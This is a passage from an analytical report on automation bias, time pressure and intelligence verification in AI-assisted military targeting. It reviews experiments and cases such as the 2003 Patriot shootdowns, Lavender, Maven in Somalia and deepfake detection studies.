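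Dobos and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain part of this, because they had told the trainees that labels could be wrong. People also tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. However, a warning does not always have this effect, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong directives. The students had several gauges to watch, whereas the Australian trainees had a single scene. The labels also only named objects, and a system that displayed "hostile, engage" might have had more influence than one that put "rifle" next to a person.

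The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the higher-resolution version of the other set of clips, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39. Compared with the average across all the label conditions, correct labels could plausibly have done anything from slightly lowering the odds of a correct decision to more than tripling them. A very large effect of the labels is unlikely in most of the clips, but an army could not conclude from these results that its soldiers would ignore such software.

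### Random advice about whether to kill

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much greater reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

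The participants were not soldiers, and they knew that nobody would die. They could check the robot's advice only against a faint memory of the marked images, which they had glimpsed and could no longer see. With so little contrary evidence available, some of their reversals may not count as automation bias under the definition Jovchevski and colleagues use. But the robot's advice had no value, and people changed a decision to kill because of it. An officer trying to remember which of forty similar compounds had children in the courtyard could be in much the same position.

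### Why some studies find bias and others aversion

The five experiments gave people different evidence to check and measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What participants could check | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft | Answers before and after advice | 23% of answers changed |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same aircraft, easier rounds only | Answers before and after wrong advice | 18% of the public and 8% of cadets followed it |
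| *Black Box Warfare* | Information about a proposed strike | Approval of strikes based on AI or human intelligence | Less approval for AI |
| Dobos and colleagues | A video of the scene | Decisions with right, wrong and no labels | No significant effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of an image | Decisions before and after random disagreement | Most decisions reversed |

People seem to rely on a machine more when their own evidence is poor. They usually deferred to the robot when they had only a memory to go on, followed wrong advice less often when they could see part of an aircraft, and showed no clear response to labels when they could watch the scene. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this pattern to be strong evidence. But Horowitz and Kahn found a smaller effect in the same direction within a single survey, where people were about 3.5 percentage points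 more likely to change their answers on AI advice in the harder rounds. The harder rounds always came second, so tiredness may have contributed.

This matters for intelligence work, where the evidence is often poor and the person approving a target may never see the place. The Australian result gives some reason to expect independent judgement from an officer who can watch live video of a building. An officer with only a name, a coordinate and a score is in a situation closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

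High stakes alone do not explain the results. Shereshevsky argues that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and the Israeli participants were most averse to AI when a strike would cause more collateral damage. Yet Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, and most of them deferred to the machine. The stakes were imaginary in both experiments, though serving soldiers probably found them easier to picture.

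The choice of comparison may matter more. The Israeli experiments compared AI with human intelligence officers, while Holbrook and colleagues compared people's decisions before and after advice from a robot. The same person could trust a machine less than a colleague and still defer to it when unsure, which would fit both results. Some of what looks like automation bias may also be ordinary deference to a second opinion. In the study by Kahn and colleagues, the public switched 12.1% of the time on an AI's advice and 11.1% on a human's. Cadets switched 6.5% and 6.1% of the time, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the deference isn't specific to machines, an army worried about it would also have to look at how its officers treat reports from human analysts.

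Expertise also makes people rely more on their own judgement. *Algorithm aversion*, by Collins, quotes research by Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019), who found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's, but that this preference weakens when the alternative is their own estimate. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithms less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This may help explain why the Australian trainees, who had practised shooting decisions before, paid so little attention to the labels.

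None of these experiments reproduces months of routine use. A cadet who sees ten aircraft has no time to form habits, and the advice was wrong about half the time, so cadets gained nothing by trusting it. Software that was wrong that often would not stay in service long. Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids, so these short experiments may underestimate how often an experienced user would follow wrong advice.

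The number of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky compares a hypothetical human team that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if officers were so averse to the machine that they rejected nine in ten of its proposals, they would approve about 1,800, which is 18 times the human team's total. A low approval rate can still produce many wrongful strikes if a small share of the approved targets are wrong.

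### Bad advice and bad evidence

The largest gap in this research is that most studies vary the advice and leave the underlying evidence intact. In the aircraft task, the AI could be wrong but the picture was always genuine, so a careful person could notice the conflict. Dobos and colleagues likewise put false labels on a genuine video, and the Israeli experiments varied who supplied the intelligence and how much detail participants received.

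The cadets' low error rate in the easier rounds depended on a picture that contradicted the AI. Degraded input removes this protection, because a recommendation based on an outdated record will match it. There is no reason to assume that the cadets would do as well if the picture were five years out of date.

Researchers could test whether officers stop looking further when a record and an AI recommendation agree. They would give officers target files in which the software wrongly recommends a strike, either because it misread a record that correctly describes a civilian building or because it correctly read a record that is out of date. Every file would include a recent satellite image that shows the truth, but officers would have to open it themselves. Researchers would then compare how often officers opened the image in each version. Another group would see the outdated record without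 a recommendation, because officers might trust an official file just as much without one.

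## What faster decisions do to checking

An officer can be short of time for two reasons. In air defence the incoming missile sets the deadline, and a crew may have a minute or less to identify it and fire. In targeting, the shortage usually comes from too many cases for too few reviewers, and the average time available is

time per case = (reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of cases

A commander can allow more time to check each target by adding staff, allowing more days or asking for fewer targets. But an air-defence crew cannot extend the minute before a missile lands, so it has to do much of its checking in advance, for example by loading the right identification codes and learning which friendly aircraft the software tends to mistake for missiles.

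### Experiments on time pressure

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure programmers' reliance on AI, cites seven papers as "robust evidence" that it does. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings mixed, because at least one experiment found less reliance when time was critical.

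Their own experiment is useful because the participants were experts. Twenty-eight people trained in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a working AI model. Both times, they had a time limit for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias if an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing, and the expert then switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. This happened in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates. These cases were no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth than those made without it.

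The researchers also measured how far experts moved towards the AI's figure:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that appears to draw on the same experiment, gives average scores of 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one. The difference is statistically significant but small. In the example, it would move the final estimate from about 30% to 31%.

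Some of that difference may not reflect reliance on the AI, because the formula ignores the direction of a change. An expert whose estimates only became more erratic under pressure would also score higher. But in a separate regression that accounts for direction, the AI's figure also carried more weight when time was short.

The AI also helped the experts. Time pressure made their unaided estimates worse, and the AI's advice reduced this effect. On average, rushed experts did better with the imperfect AI than without it.

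The order in which people see information may matter more when they are hurried. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports mixed results overall, but people under time pressure were quicker and over-relied on the AI more when its answer came first. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. A targeting screen that opens with a recommendation uses the same order.

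Taking longer does not always improve a decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers did not assign the deliberation times, so difficult cases may explain both the delay and the rejections. Extra time probably helps an officer most when there is independent evidence to look at.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

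The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at threats. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks the threats, and a person authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

The Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery sent an electronic identification query and received no reply. The inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for one type of query, which made the accident more likely. The Patriot crew had about a minute to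 decide and fired in what it believed was self-defence. Ten days later the software misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The missing reply from the Tornado was weak evidence that it was a missile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not reply either. The battery also depended on another unit to relay its communications with headquarters, so the crew had few ways to find out which it was.

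In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Kahn and colleagues recount that the board blamed a chain of human and technical failures, including an operating philosophy, displays and software that did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default.

That default made sense for ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time, but most of what flew over Iraq was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that believed every alarm would usually have been wrong.

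Army training did little to prepare crews for this. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged operators to trust the system. In at least some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the launch against a misidentified aircraft. Human approval added little protection because crews had learned to react quickly and believe the system's classification.

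Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators followed the software even though they had noticed errors in some displays. This resembles the strong form of automation bias, but knowing that a display is sometimes wrong is not evidence that a particular blip is a friendly aircraft. The Tornado's case seems at least as much a failure of preparation, since the codes, the communications link and the training all had to be in place before the crew had its minute to decide.

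### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Its crew knew of intelligence warnings about an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before.

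The ship's Aegis system has similar capabilities to Patriot, but the Navy expected its sailors to take a larger part in identifying aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but that the crew reported a descending military one.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a code in the mode that civilian airliners use. But the crew, rather than the software, decided what kind of aircraft it was. One sailor reported a code in a military mode, which the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought his equipment might still have been set to the airfield's range and picked up a military aircraft there. The large screen in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he relied on his crew, who told him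 that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. It suggested that stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. On this account, the crew misread accurate data from Aegis rather than deciding to distrust it, so "algorithm aversion" is probably the wrong name for the error, even though the result was the same as if they had rejected the data.

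Haste contributed to opposite errors. The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification of the Tornado, while the Vincennes crew acted against largely correct data about the airliner. Advice to trust the machine less might therefore have prevented only the first error. Both crews expected an attack and had little time to check whether they were right.

A 1991 Navy training manual told sailors to have friendly aircraft look at any contact that did not answer an identification query, or to assume it was an enemy if there was too little time for that check. The manual also warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. The rule protects a ship from a real attack, but a friendly aircraft with the same fault as the Tornado would also be treated as an enemy if time was short.

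### Lavender and the time for each name

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that early in the Gaza war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

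The arithmetic shows how much the length of a review matters:

| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Ten reviewers, eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | Under 3 days |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 77 days |

A hundred reviewers could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in about eight days. An army at war might struggle to find a hundred suitable analysts, but if Abraham's account is right, the pace resulted largely from decisions about staffing and priorities.

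Ten minutes would not have helped much if the reviewers had still checked only the target's sex. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man who had acquired a militant's old phone. To catch the second error, they would need evidence about who was using the phone, and time to look at it.

The list reportedly had 37,000 people at its peak, so a 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the size of the list is not the number of people Israel attacked. The error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names and may have changed as the system or its inputs changed.

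The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In 2026 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also disputed the reports of approvals within seconds.

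The denial and the allegation may partly describe different things, because an army can require an independent examination while officers under pressure treat a name in a database as already checked. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could show how long the reviews took, but Israel has not published any.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) tries to find out what faster targeting does to civilians. Shabibi did the work for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, in partnership with The Intercept. American forces began using Maven's computer vision at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. Shabibi compared the alleged US strikes that Airwars had recorded in the two years before that date with those in the two years after.

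Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary on a little-known website, gives the counts used to calculate the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

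Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the added strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from a rise in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes in the first period, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

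American policy changed over the same period. In March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The "before" period therefore includes some months under the looser rules. Comparing only those months with the period after Maven's arrival would be fairer, though eight months may contain too few strikes for a clear answer.

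The study cannot isolate the effect of AI, as Shabibi accepts. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Airwars (2026) reported that when it and The Independent asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had been used in specific strikes. The death counts are also disputed. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia.

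Those two were Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter, who died in a strike near El Buur in April 2018. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that a task force watched live video of their pickup truck and mistook the woman and child for one adult man. The military's review found that analysts had disagreed about who was in the vehicle and felt pressure to strike as quickly as possible, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023). In an interview that also appears in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia that year said there was "almost no quality control" in vetting strikes.

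The strike happened four months after Maven's arrival, but these accounts do not report that AI played any part in it. Hurried analysts can misidentify people even when no software is involved. A before-and-after comparison would still count these deaths in the Maven period.

Shabibi reasonably concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. But the looser rules could also hide a benefit, because more civilians might have died under them without the software.

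### The case for speed

The attack on USS Stark in 1987 shows the danger of acting too slowly. The frigate fired no defensive weapons before two Iraqi missiles hit it, and 37 sailors died. A crew that waits for certainty when a missile is already in flight may lose the ship, so automatic engagement can save lives when few friendly aircraft are in the area.

Speed can also improve the intelligence behind a strike on a moving target. If a mobile rocket launcher leaves its position after 20 minutes, an attack an hour after the last sighting may hit an empty field or people who have since arrived. Software that shortens the delay removes one source of outdated information. It doesn't help in this way with a building that analysts classified years earlier, because striking an hour sooner doesn't update the record.

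Fast detection also doesn't guarantee correct identification. Shabibi recounts a 2019 raid near Barisha, Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. Whoever the men were, the software had detected a vehicle, and someone still had to establish who was in it.

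Shereshevsky accepts that military AI may help armed forces distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. These claims are plausible, but the Somalia figures do not support them, and Palantir sells the product. In the experiment with pathologists, AI advice reduced the loss of accuracy caused by time pressure, which offers the claims some indirect support.

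The strongest practical argument for decision-support software is that it can free time for difficult cases. Suppose a team of ten has 80 working hours a day, and each target takes two hours to prepare and half an hour to check. The team can finish 32 targets a day. If software cuts preparation to ten minutes, the team can either spend about 2 hours 20 minutes checking each of the 32 targets or keep the half-hour check and process 120.

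If 3% of the proposed targets are wrong and a half-hour check catches 60% of the errors, the number of wrong targets that get through rises from about 0.4 a day to 1.4. Each check is as good as before, but more errors get through because commanders use the saved time on more targets. The compressed planning before the Iran campaign suggests that commanders at war will be tempted to do this.

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a legal scholar, see a danger even when every target is lawful. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back partly because they could not find or process more targets, and software weakens that limit. Among other responses, they propose presuming that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Such a rule could encourage the defending side to place more of its forces among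 civilians.

Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. A rule that requires approval but sets no minimum time or evidence for it would allow a 20-second review.

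## Human analysts and machines at detecting distorted intelligence

Extra time to review a report helps only if the reviewer can tell bad intelligence from good. People do this poorly when they judge a statement or a video by itself. Software can do very well on forgeries like those it was trained on, but it often fails on new kinds. A fair comparison of people and software has to count the genuine material each wrongly rejects as well as the fakes each catches.

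### Hit rates, false alarms and d-prime

An analyst's hit rate is the share of false reports that the analyst flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine reports that the analyst flags. Suppose two analysts each read 200 reports, 100 genuine and 100 planted by an opponent.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted reports flagged (hit rate) | 80% | 60% |
| Genuine reports flagged (false-alarm rate) | 60% | 20% |
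| Overall accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 1.09 |

Analyst A catches more planted reports but is mostly just more suspicious. The measure d-prime (d′) separates suspicion from skill:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. For analyst B, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), or 1.09. Someone who guesses scores 0, however suspicious they are. If B became suspicious enough to catch 80% of the planted reports, as A does, B would wrongly flag about 40% of the genuine ones, compared with A's 60%.

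When planted reports are rare, most of B's warnings will be mistaken. If 20 reports in 1,000 are planted, B will flag 12 of them along with 196 genuine ones.

### How well people spot lies and fakes

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. They were right 54% of the time. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Police officers and judges seem to do no better than students. An interrogator who can check a story against other facts has a better chance, but these studies mostly measured whether people could spot a liar from speech and behaviour.

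People do about as badly with deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or text that AI has generated or altered. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), which was not clearly better than guessing. Accuracy was 57% for video and 52% for text. Feedback, help from AI and similar aids raised average accuracy to about 65%. For faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 62% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve detection.

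A low hit rate can make people look worse at detecting fakes than they are. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people five-second silent clips of someone speaking in public, some real and some made by recent video generators. Participants identified 52.6% of the fakes, which the researchers describe as near chance, but wrongly flagged only 24% of the real clips. Someone guessing would have flagged both kinds equally often, so participants did have some skill (a d′ of about 0.77), although they missed nearly half the fakes.

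### Inconsistent source grades

Intelligence analysts have more evidence to use than a face or a voice, including NATO's letter-and-number grades. The letter and the number should be separate judgements, but research from the 1960s found that people mostly gave matching grades such as A1, B2 or C3. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to compare reports with different grades, and separately to estimate a probability for each grade. In about a third of cases, their two answers conflicted or did not clearly agree.

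David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and others reported in 2023 that analysts who rated the same grades twice were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted, as in A5 (a completely reliable source with an improbable claim). Later experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public did not confirm this and suggested that the earlier result may have come from the scoring formula. Conflicting grades affected the analysts no less than they affected the public.

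The 74 analysts were also inconsistent when comparing E1 information, which comes from an unreliable source but is confirmed by others, with A5 information. They thought E1 was more likely to be accurate but A5 was more trustworthy. A supervisor could therefore get opposite answers about the same two reports by changing one word in the question.

### Tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

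Intelligence agencies try to reduce such problems with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for reasoning about evidence. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is supposed to prevent confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

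Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had recently learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with others from the same cohort who had not. The analysts received statistics about four fictional tribes and estimated the chance that a person belonged to each. The ACH group was, if anything, slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less likely to add up properly.

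Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied how the 50 analysts in that experiment reasoned. The trained analysts skipped some of the steps and made less use of how common each tribe was. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. Both papers rely on the same analysts, so they amount to one test of the technique. In another test, published in 2019, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

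Two small tests cannot show that ACH never works, and neither measured whether it helps an analyst recognise a planted report. The design of the table gives some reason to doubt that it does, because an analyst who receives three copies of one informant's story can enter them in three rows, and nothing in the table shows that they are the same evidence. ACH might still help if the analyst adds "someone planted this report" as an explanation and looks for evidence against it.

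Mandel and colleagues had more success by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then combining the answers of several analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. The method works well when analysts make different mistakes, but it would not correct an error they all made because they read the same false report.

### Machine detectors and new forgeries

Deepfake detectors learn from known fakes. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, using videos from seven recent generators. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

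One detector scored 94.3% on a 2025 collection of celebrity deepfakes but 49.8% on the new videos. It scored 34.5% on clips from commercial generators, which means it tended to rate real videos as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. The best of the nine detectors scored 69.7% on the new videos. The human participants' d′ of 0.77 equals an AUROC of about 71% by a standard conversion, so they were roughly as good as the best detector.

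The results were worse for the kind of footage an intelligence service might collect after an attack or a disaster. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on generated videos of crises. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine videos, the detectors caught on average only 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from open-source generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed ones. Flagging 5% of all videos at random would have caught about as many fakes.

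Developers can train a detector to recognize a new type of fake once they have examples. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), a detector trained on one version of a deepfake collection scored 99.7% on that version and 90.2% on the next, released only months later. After training on the newer version, the same type of detector scored above 99% on it. An intelligence service may not have examples in time, because an opponent can keep a generator private until it is needed.

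Laboratory scores are therefore weak evidence of a detector's value in a crisis. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) notes that scores on standard tests keep rising without a matching improvement on fakes found in practice. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), no commercial system reached 90% accuracy in a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Audio detectors have the same problem. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that no training set can cover every new voice generator and recording condition, and that real and synthetic speech will increasingly overlap as generators improve.

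There is less evidence about written reports. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which software was right 73% of the time and people 55%. A professional forger would probably take more care than someone writing a fake hotel review. *WikiContradict* (Hou et al., 2024) tests how language models handle contradictory sources, using conflicting passages from Wikipedia. The models tested often failed to tell the reader about the conflict, especially when noticing it took some reasoning. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

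The best-known figures for military object recognition are also old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30% in snow. The Pentagon does not appear to have published comparable figures for the current system. Bloomberg's figures do not include false-alarm rates, so they do not show whether the soldiers were better at telling tanks from other objects or just more willing to call something a tank.

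### People and detectors on the same videos

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors. They began the work after a US judge asked them to make a deepfake of him chopping wood and their detectors failed to recognise the results as fake. Their experiments used a standard collection of videos, mostly of people facing the camera, and a new one of people doing ordinary things at home, filmed on their own devices.

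| Average accuracy | Standard videos | Home videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74% | 78% |
| One detector | 61% | 54% |
| People combined | 89% | 93% |
| Detectors combined | 87% | 61% |
| People and detectors combined | 94% | 92% |

People mostly erred by accepting fakes, while detectors mostly erred by flagging genuine videos, so combining the two helped with the standard videos. With the home videos, adding the detectors did not improve on the combined judgement of the approximately six people who rated each video.

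The combination of people and detectors also made no high-confidence errors, partly because averaging pulls confident answers towards the middle. The combined detectors made such errors on fewer than 1% of the home videos, even though they were right only 61% of the time.

Machines are better than people at detecting some fake still images. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and software detect fake faces and videos. The University of Florida (2026), where they work, reports that the software was up to 97% accurate on still faces, while people did no better than chance. On videos, people did better than the software, which fell to chance. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, so the 97% may not hold for images from newer generators.

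### When teams beat the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments on people working with AI. In more than 95% of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as in military decision support. They compared each team's performance with that of the human alone and the AI alone, and expressed the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

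On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23). The team beat both partners when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In classifying the hotel reviews, the software did better than people working alone, but pairing it with a person lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%. In the same experiment's bird-identification task, the software was also right 73% of the time, but people working alone reached 81% and the team reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

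An intelligence service would struggle to apply this finding because it often doesn't know whether its analysts or its detector will be more accurate. A detector that outperformed the analysts on last year's forgeries may do no better than chance on this year's.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and again finds that human-AI teams beat people working alone (g = 0.53) but not whichever of the two does better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

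Teams in the newer review did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the deepfake experiment, people and detectors instead judged each video separately before the researchers combined their answers, so the machine's answer could not influence the person's. This may help explain why the combination did better than either alone on the standard videos, though no one has compared the two arrangements on intelligence reports.

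### The false missile alerts

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had let data from a test exercise into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within minutes that the warning was false.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alert. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers and missiles, showed a few incoming missiles, then hundreds. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing with no sensible pattern, the figures differed between command centres, and the sensors again showed no attack.

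On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm before ground radar could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He did not fully trust the system and thought that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, but he later said that he had been far from certain. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches.

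The American officers could check the warnings against radars and satellites that did not depend on the test data or the broken chip. Petrov relied on a sensible belief about how an attack would look, but a small first strike against Soviet command centres would have looked much like what he saw. He also rejected the warning at a time when Soviet leaders had told their intelligence officers to look for signs of an American attack.

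People often cite these cases to argue for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The cases show that people can reject a machine's high-confidence warning under extreme pressure, but they cannot show how well people distinguish real attacks from false alarms, because all three warnings were false. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right all three times, with a false-alarm rate of zero and an unknown hit rate.

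### The Kabul strike

People can also find a threat where there is none. On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, American analysts used drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. Reports warning of another attack had mentioned a car of that kind.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. He picked up colleagues, stopped at the group's office and loaded containers of water into the car. The analysts linked the office to Islamic State and thought the containers held explosives. The strike killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children.

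The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the strike, but he thought the child was easy to miss at the time.

Hours of surveillance gave the analysts many observations but little independent evidence. Aid workers also make stops and carry heavy containers, so each new sighting did little to distinguish a bomber from an ordinary driver. More video of the same car could easily make the analysts more confident without improving their accuracy. They needed a different kind of source, such as someone who could identify the office or the driver.

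Fear of another bombing may also have made them readier to see a threat. Signal detection theory, the source of d′, shows when this is reasonable. If p is the chance of a threat before the new evidence arrives, a person should act when the evidence's likelihood ratio is greater than

(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

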